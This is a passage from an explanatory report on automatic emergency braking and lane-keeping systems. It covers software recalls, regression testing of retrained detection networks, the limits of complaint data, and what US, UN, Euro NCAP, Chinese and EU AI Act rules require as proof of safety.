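Another recall covered 239 Autocar trucks from model years 2025 and 2026, in which a software error switched AEB off whenever the truck turned. A warning light came on, and AEB returned once the wheels were straight. From December 2025, Autocar offered a free software update to fix the error, according to The Brake Report's *Autocar Recalls 2025–2026 Xpeditor Trucks for AEB Fault*. The published description does not suggest that a trained network was at fault.

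An update can also introduce a fault. In autumn 2021, Tesla had to withdraw version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver assistance program, because of problems with collision warnings and unexpected braking, according to TechYes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*. NHTSA's file on phantom braking mentions Recall 21V846, apparently the formal recall of that version. Neither source identifies a learned component as the cause. Complaints about phantom braking rose after the withdrawal, so the faulty version cannot fully explain them.

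New networks can also be part of a remedy. NHTSA has closed an investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon, which moves a car slowly through a car park without a driver in it. Particle.news' *NHTSA Closes Tesla Smart Summon Probe After Low-Speed Incidents, Citing Software Fixes* reports that Tesla had issued six updates in 2025, one of which added an extra object-detection network. This suggests that detection was part of the problem, though other changes dealt with blocked cameras and moving gates.

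### What to test again after retraining

Autocar's engineers could look for the line of code that switched the brake off, but a retrained network has no such line to find because training can change any of its parameters. Training that stops a network from reacting to shadows might also make it miss a dark car parked under a bridge. Tests of the repair therefore have to include real hazards that resemble the false ones.

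When engineers run both versions on the same recordings, comparing the totals is not enough. Suppose the old network missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 90. That could mean that the new network finds 50 people the old one missed, but misses 40 people the old one found. If b is the number found only by the old version and c the number found only by the new one, a simple test of the difference is

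z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

Here z = 10/√90, or about 1.05. Values between −2 and 2 are common when two networks are equally good, so the improvement could easily be chance. The 40 new misses also need to be reviewed individually. If most of them are cyclists in shade, the new version has a new weakness that doesn't show in its better total.

The software around the network may also need new settings. Retraining can shift the network's scores, so that a threshold of 0.5 produces more false detections. A tracker that tolerates two missed images may fail if the new network misses three in a row, and a monitor like SMIRK's has to be checked against the new training data. Engineers then have to repeat closed-loop simulations and at least some track tests for every camera and car model that will receive the update. Results on brake wear or the strength of the camera bracket remain valid if those parts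 have not changed.

Reports from the road also need to be matched to the version of the system involved. Both Fords in the BlueCruise crashes had the same hardware and software versions, which were still the latest available, so the two crashes concern one system. The 347 Freightliner reports are harder to interpret because they cover six model years and several braking systems. NHTSA has asked Daimler for the software version of every truck, and for the date and reason of each relevant change. With that information, it can check whether an update reduced false braking. The total number of reports could hide such an improvement if another version made the problem worse.

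Old and new versions can also remain on the road together for a long time. More than a year after Paccar began notifying owners, about 70 percent of the recalled trucks (155,240) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V915* (2026).

### Why complaints do not give a failure rate

The number of reports depends on how often a fault occurs and how often someone reports it. If vehicles drive a total distance D, false braking occurs λ times per kilometre and people report a share ρ of those events, the expected number of reports is

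R = D · λ · ρ

The 347 Freightliner reports could represent about 3,500 events if drivers report one in ten, or about 350,000 if they report one in a thousand. A single complaint can also cover many trucks. One complaint in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11530075* came from a fleet of more than 700 and described excessive false braking and warnings.

The Tesla case has about 27 times as many reports per vehicle as the Freightliner case. This ratio does not measure how much more often Teslas braked falsely, because nearly all the Tesla reports came from the company's own records, the cases concern different functions, and long-distance trucks cover far more kilometres than cars. Publicity also affects the number of reports. NHTSA found that complaints about Tesla coincided with a recall, the opening of the agency's investigation and press coverage.

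Compulsory reporting has a similar weakness, because manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn of. In the US, they must report certain crashes that occur while a car is controlling both steering and speed. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain this gap. Tesla learned of most of its incidents through data sent by the cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from an NTSB call after a month.

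Missed detections are even less likely to be reported than false braking. Drivers notice when a car brakes unnecessarily. If the detector misses a pedestrian but the driver brakes in time, the driver has no reason to suspect a fault, and there is no crash to investigate. Many such misses could therefore occur without producing any complaints.

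## What approval rules and ratings demand as proof

Crash totals and complaints become available only after many cars are on the road. Before that, the public depends on approval rules, which limit what carmakers may sell, and on ratings, which help buyers compare cars. In the United States, the main rule for emergency braking is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, adopted in 2024. Carmakers certify that their own cars comply, and NHTSA can test the cars later but does not approve them in advance.

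### The four requirements of FMVSS No. 127

NHTSA (2024) set out the standard's four requirements when it answered petitions from carmakers who wanted changes.

| Requirement | What the car must do | What this leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Operating range | Warn and brake at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians | How early and how hard it brakes above the tested speeds |
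| Avoidance on a track | Touch neither a vehicle target, at up to 100 km/h, nor a pedestrian dummy, in daylight or darkness | How it responds to other clothes, poses and weather |
| False activation | Not brake hard in two staged scenes without a hazard | How often it brakes falsely in traffic |
| Malfunction detection | Detect faults and blocked sensors, and tell the driver | Whether it misses people when nothing is broken or blocked |

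Under the standard, cars must avoid the vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h (62 mph), the speed given in most accounts, when the test driver also brakes but not hard enough. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* describes the 2023 proposal, which set a limit of 80 km/h for tests in which the driver does not brake. The final rule kept separate limits for the two kinds of test.

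NHTSA's standard still requires the car to brake at speeds between 100 and 145 km/h, but no track test measures how well it does so. Carmakers asked the agency to define when a collision is "imminent" and what it means for the system to "operate", and it declined. The two Ford Mustang Mach-Es that hit stationary cars at 117 and 120 km/h were in this untested range. Braking only for the last tenth of a second would have slowed them by about 3 km/h, and the standard sets no minimum speed reduction at those speeds.

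The darkness tests cover the conditions in which 77 percent of US pedestrian deaths happen, according to NHTSA. But the test track is almost completely dark, and the dummy's appearance is standardised. A car could pass and still have trouble with pedestrians under street lights or in reflective workwear, as some cars did in the IIHS and ADAC tests.

In the two false-activation tests, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches, and between two parked cars. The plate mainly tests radar, and neither scene includes the shadows that drivers often reported in Tesla's phantom-braking case. Passing both tests gives almost no evidence about the rate of false braking, which can be measured only over millions of kilometres of driving.

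NHTSA considered two alternatives to these tests: having makers document that they had followed a recognised development process, or having cars store data about activations. The first would have brought some of the maker's safety analysis into the rule. The final standard includes neither, so a maker can certify a car without showing anyone its training data, its hazard analysis or the detector's miss rate.

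The malfunction requirement covers a camera blocked by snow, because the system can detect the blockage, but it does not cover functional insufficiencies, such as a detector that misses a man in a reflective suit. Carmakers asked for a test procedure for the malfunction requirement. NHTSA refused in 2024 but has since proposed one.

### One failed run is enough

The avoidance tests allow no contact, and a car that passes one run and fails the next does not comply. Petitioners including the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the US, asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to allow several attempts, for example by requiring five passes in seven runs. NHTSA rejected both requests.

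UN Regulation No. 152, the corresponding rule in Europe and Japan, is more lenient than the American standard. It requires two passes in each test condition and allows a third run if one of the first two fails. The table shows the chance that a car passes one condition under each rule, assuming runs are independent.

| True success rate per run | One run | Two passes in up to three runs | Five passes in seven runs |
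|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 22.7% |

Repeated runs make a good car more likely to pass and, in the seven-run scheme, a poor car more likely to fail. The difference from single-run testing grows with the number of conditions. If NHTSA tested a car once in each of 40 conditions, a car that succeeds in 99 percent of runs would have only a 67 percent chance of passing all 40. If each condition instead required two passes in up to three runs, that chance would be 98.8 percent.

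A maker that wants a 95 percent chance of passing all 40 runs needs a success rate of about 99.87 percent per run. Demonstrating that rate by the formula for failure-free trials would take about 2,300 runs, so the no-contact rule puts pressure on makers to build in a margin. The rule gives the public much less information, because a single pass supports a claim of only 5 percent reliability and the standard does not require makers to publish the tests behind their certificates.

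Granting the request to allow contact at 10 km/h would have let cars brake only a few hundredths of a second later. With braking at 9 m/s², a car travelling at 40 km/h hits the target at 10 km/h if it starts braking 0.04 seconds too late. At 80 km/h, a delay of 0.02 seconds has the same result. Both delays are shorter than the 0.1 seconds between images from a camera that takes ten per second. The Alliance also cited NHTSA tests of three cars in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a car that would have stopped just short of the target brakes 0.15 seconds later, it hits the target at 20 km/h when travelling at 40 km/h, or at 28 km/h when travelling at 80 km/h. Makers can compensate for this variation only by making the system brake earlier.

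NHTSA replied that makers control how much their cars vary and that the standard does not specify when braking starts. Both points are true, but tyres limit how hard a car can brake, so a car that has to stop short of the target every time has few ways to gain a margin other than braking earlier.

### Why full avoidance requires early braking

The Alliance's most serious objection, which simple physics partly supports, is that the standard will make cars brake erratically. To avoid a stationary car at 80 km/h, full braking at 9 m/s² has to begin 1.23 seconds before impact. A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² can move 1.8 metres, roughly the width of a car, in about 0.85 seconds. The automatic brake therefore has to act nearly 0.4 seconds before an alert driver's last chance to steer around the obstacle. Below about 55 km/h this conflict disappears, because the last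 moment for braking comes after the last moment for steering.

Regulation No. 152 largely avoids the conflict by allowing some collisions. A car must avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h, but at 60 km/h it may hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² can meet both limits by starting about 0.6 seconds before impact, when it is too late to swerve. To avoid the collision at 60 km/h, it would have to start braking 0.93 seconds before impact.

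Pedestrians pose the same problem. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 60 km/h and a woman is walking at 5 km/h towards the middle of its path. When the car has to start braking, she is still about 40 centimetres outside its path and could stop. The system has to predict whether she will, so even a perfect detector would not resolve the problem.

Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance also objected to the speeds and following distances in the tests. In one test, both vehicles travel at 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres apart, and the lead vehicle brakes. If it slows at 5 m/s², the following car has to begin full braking within about 1.5 seconds. The closing speed is zero at first, so the usual time-to-collision formula gives no warning. After half a second the gap has shrunk by only about 60 centimetres, and the lead vehicle's width in the camera image has grown by about 5 percent.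 A camera-only system has to distinguish this growth from ordinary flicker in its bounding boxes.

The standard also prohibits a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. This keeps the protection on, but a driver whose car brakes falsely must tolerate this until the maker fixes the software. The two staged scenes are therefore a weak safeguard against false braking, the standard's most likely side effect.

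### Whether carmakers can comply by 2029

NHTSA defended the 2029 deadline partly by citing its tests of 2023 models. One car had avoided the vehicle target at every speed and in every scenario, although not in every run of the hardest test. The car cost less than the average new car, and its maker had not designed it for the standard. The Alliance answered that one car passing some of the time does not show that a whole fleet can pass every time. It also pointed out that none of the cars in NHTSA's 2020 research had met all the requirements.

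NHTSA's best evidence of progress came from IIHS tests, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10 percent for the 2023 model year to 56 percent for 2024. That speed is below NHTSA's maximum, and the target was a vehicle, so the figure doesn't measure performance with pedestrians at night. NHTSA also argued that the law lets it require technology that does not yet exist, and that a standard can therefore be practicable even if no current car meets all of it.

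The Alliance went to court on 17 January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold the following month, after the new administration asked for time to review the standard.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published by NHTSA, quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". It cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

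The announcement does not give the number of cars, the test speeds or the share of failed runs. NHTSA's description would fit a car that touches the target in one run out of ten at 80 km/h, and also a car that never reacts to a pedestrian in the dark. The first needs a slightly larger margin, while the second may need a new camera, a new network or better headlights. The results also do not show whether the detector, the braking logic or the brakes were responsible.

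The agency's notice, quoted by Land Line, gives a more practical reason for the delay. Makers decide on designs years before a car goes on sale, and they may not sell a model they cannot certify by the deadline. The concern is reasonable even if most cars could comply in time, because a maker needs confidence in its results well before 2029.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years and about 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The second argument is weak because those cars have AEB largely as a result of a voluntary 2016 commitment by carmakers that covers only low speeds, and most deaths and injuries happen above those speeds, at more than 40 km/h. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026)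 reports that the 20 participating carmakers have now extended the commitment to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms).

The argument about time is stronger. The 2025 models went on sale about five years before the original deadline, so their failures show that the fleet was not ready then but do not rule out readiness by 2029. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. A two-year delay would lose part of that benefit, although less if makers keep improving their systems anyway. A Reuters report carried by Boursorama puts the standard's annual cost at $354 million and its net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion.

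The Alliance's head, John Bozzella, says in the same report that without substantial changes the standard will make cars behave unpredictably and may lead makers to withdraw some models. The public record contains little data to test the claim about false braking. In its 2024 petition, the Alliance's only new evidence on whether makers could meet the no-contact requirement was a set of simulations of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. NHTSA has now asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. The most useful data would compare the same car with its present settings and with settings that pass the standard, over the same millions of recorded kilometres.

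The new deadline of September 2031 for large makers is a proposal, with 60 days for public comment after publication. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts a final rule that changes it. Some reports treat the new deadline as settled. Land Line writes that large makers "now have until" September 2031, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls it a decision in the title of its statement.

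### A Tesla that passed the ratings tests

Earlier in 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* reported that Model Ys built from 12 November 2025 had passed four new driver-assistance tests, including pedestrian braking and lane keeping assistance, and the four older ones, which include lane departure warning. These tests belong to the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which informs buyers but does not decide whether a maker may sell a car.

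The announcement is consistent with the later proposal, because it concerns one model and the proposal covers nearly every new light vehicle. Passing the ratings tests does not show that the Model Y meets FMVSS No. 127, which has its own speeds, scenarios and pass criteria. But the result is evidence that at least one car on sale can do well in a demanding pedestrian test.

Tesla's "first to pass" result is weaker evidence about its rivals than it seems, because some of them may not have gone through the tests yet. NHTSA had planned to introduce the new tests with 2026 models but postponed them to the 2027 model year after objections from the Alliance (NHTSA, 2025). The Alliance had argued that very few vehicles would qualify for top ratings under the original schedule, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.

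A pass or fail result also doesn't show by how much a car passed or failed. The announcement does not give how close the Model Y came to the dummy, how many times the car was tested or how early it detected the dummy. An engineer comparing two versions of a detector would need those figures, since both versions could pass even if the newer one detected the dummy three images later.

### What European approval adds

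In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 152, an approval authority has to certify a type of car before the maker can sell it. An independent technical service carries out or witnesses the tests.

| | FMVSS No. 127 | UN Regulation No. 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies the car | The maker | An approval authority |
| Stationary vehicle, driver not braking | No contact at up to 80 km/h | No contact at up to 40 km/h, reduced impact speed at up to 60 km/h |
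| Light in pedestrian tests | Daylight and darkness | Daylight |
| Failed runs | None allowed | Some allowed, up to a limit |
| Safety analysis | Not reviewed before sale | Reviewed by the technical service |
| Training data | Not reviewed before sale | No specific review |

The European rule has easier track tests but requires more documentation. The manufacturer must explain how the system works, what it does when something fails and how its design avoids unnecessary braking. The technical service then checks these claims, including against a list of scenes that might cause a false reaction. If a car fails a test run, the manufacturer must analyse the cause with the technical service. If the test set-up did not cause the failure, the technical service may test additional speeds.

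This review could reveal a weakness that a passed track test would not, but it was designed for electronic control systems in general. It mainly covers faults and their effects, while a detector's most likely weakness is a functional insufficiency. A maker could describe sensor failures and backup modes thoroughly without mentioning that its training images contained few wheelchair users. The cause of a failed run is also harder to find when it lies in a network's learned weights.

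Neither set of track tests requires a sample of ordinary traffic. Two passes in two runs support a claim of at least 22 percent reliability in that one condition, so confidence in a European approval has to come mostly from the document review and the maker's own testing. The group now revising the UN rules has pedestrian collisions at night on its agenda, and a requirement covering them would close the clearest gap with the American standard.

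Retraining poses a further problem for type approval, because the authority approved the car with a particular version of its software. UN Regulation No. 156 requires makers to track software versions, which creates a record of which network is in which car, and to assess whether an update affects an approved function. It does not specify how many old tests a maker must repeat after retraining, which can change a network's behaviour without changing its code.

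### Lane warnings can come after the line

UN Regulation No. 130 covers lane departure warning in trucks and buses. The system has to work above 60 km/h, and the test takes place at about 65 km/h on a dry road with markings in good condition. The vehicle drifts to each side at two rates between 0.1 and 0.8 metres per second. The warning must come by the time the front wheel is 30 centimetres beyond the outer edge of the line. At a drift of 0.5 metres per second, the wheel reaches that point 0.6 seconds after crossing the edge.

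This is a modest test of learned perception. A detector that places the line 20 centimetres too far out could still pass if the system normally warns at the line. Four drifts over fresh paint also do not show how the detector performs with worn markings, wet reflections or tar seams. The test does not count false warnings over a long drive either.

For cars and vans, the EU requires an emergency lane-keeping system that combines a warning with corrective steering. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646, the warning must work from 65 to 130 km/h and the steering from 70 to 130 km/h. Because the car steers, an approval test can measure its path as well as the time of the warning. The test can therefore catch some errors in curve fitting and control, but it depends on lines visible to the camera. The rules give no assurance that the car will find the lane where the paint has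 worn away, or recognise that it cannot.

### Ratings as a moving target

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but carmakers design for them because buyers notice the star ratings. Its 2026 protocols assess crash avoidance as a separate stage and give more weight to whether a system still works when conditions differ from the standard test. They include pedestrians in daylight and darkness, as well as cyclists and motorcyclists, so they cover far more situations than Regulation No. 152.

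To cover so many situations, Euro NCAP relies partly on results that the maker predicts, and checks a selection of them on the track. How well this works depends on how many predictions it checks. If a maker submits 100 predictions and 10 are wrong, checking 10 at random will find at least one error about 67 percent of the time. If only 2 are wrong, the chance falls to about 19 percent. Random checks still make it harder to design a car for a few known test runs, which is their main advantage over a fixed test. The rating covers what the car does but not the maker's training data.

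China is replacing its voluntary standard for AEB in light vehicles with a compulsory one, GB 39901-2025, due to take effect in 2028. The new standard follows the same general approach as the UN rule, with track tests against vehicles, pedestrians and riders of two-wheelers. The change should improve the weakest systems. However, the limited set of test targets does not represent Chinese traffic, where a detector also has to recognise heavily loaded delivery tricycles and people riding under rain capes.

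### How the EU AI Act treats cars

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, document the system, and show that it is accurate and robust. A network that triggers a car's brakes appears to be high-risk, because the Act's definition includes safety components of products that need outside approval. The Act might therefore seem to fill the gap on training data.

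But the Act handles type-approved vehicles separately. Section B of Annex I covers them, along with other products that have their own approval systems, and most of the Act's duties do not apply to them directly. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 amend the EU's vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

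A carmaker therefore does not have to prove to an AI regulator that its pedestrian images are representative. Only a new vehicle rule could impose that duty, and the phrase "taking into account" lets the Commission decide how closely such a rule follows the Act. This arrangement is sensible because two authorities approving the same brake could reach conflicting decisions. For now, though, training data is reviewed only as far as the vehicle rules require, and Regulation No. 152 does not require any information about a detector's training data.
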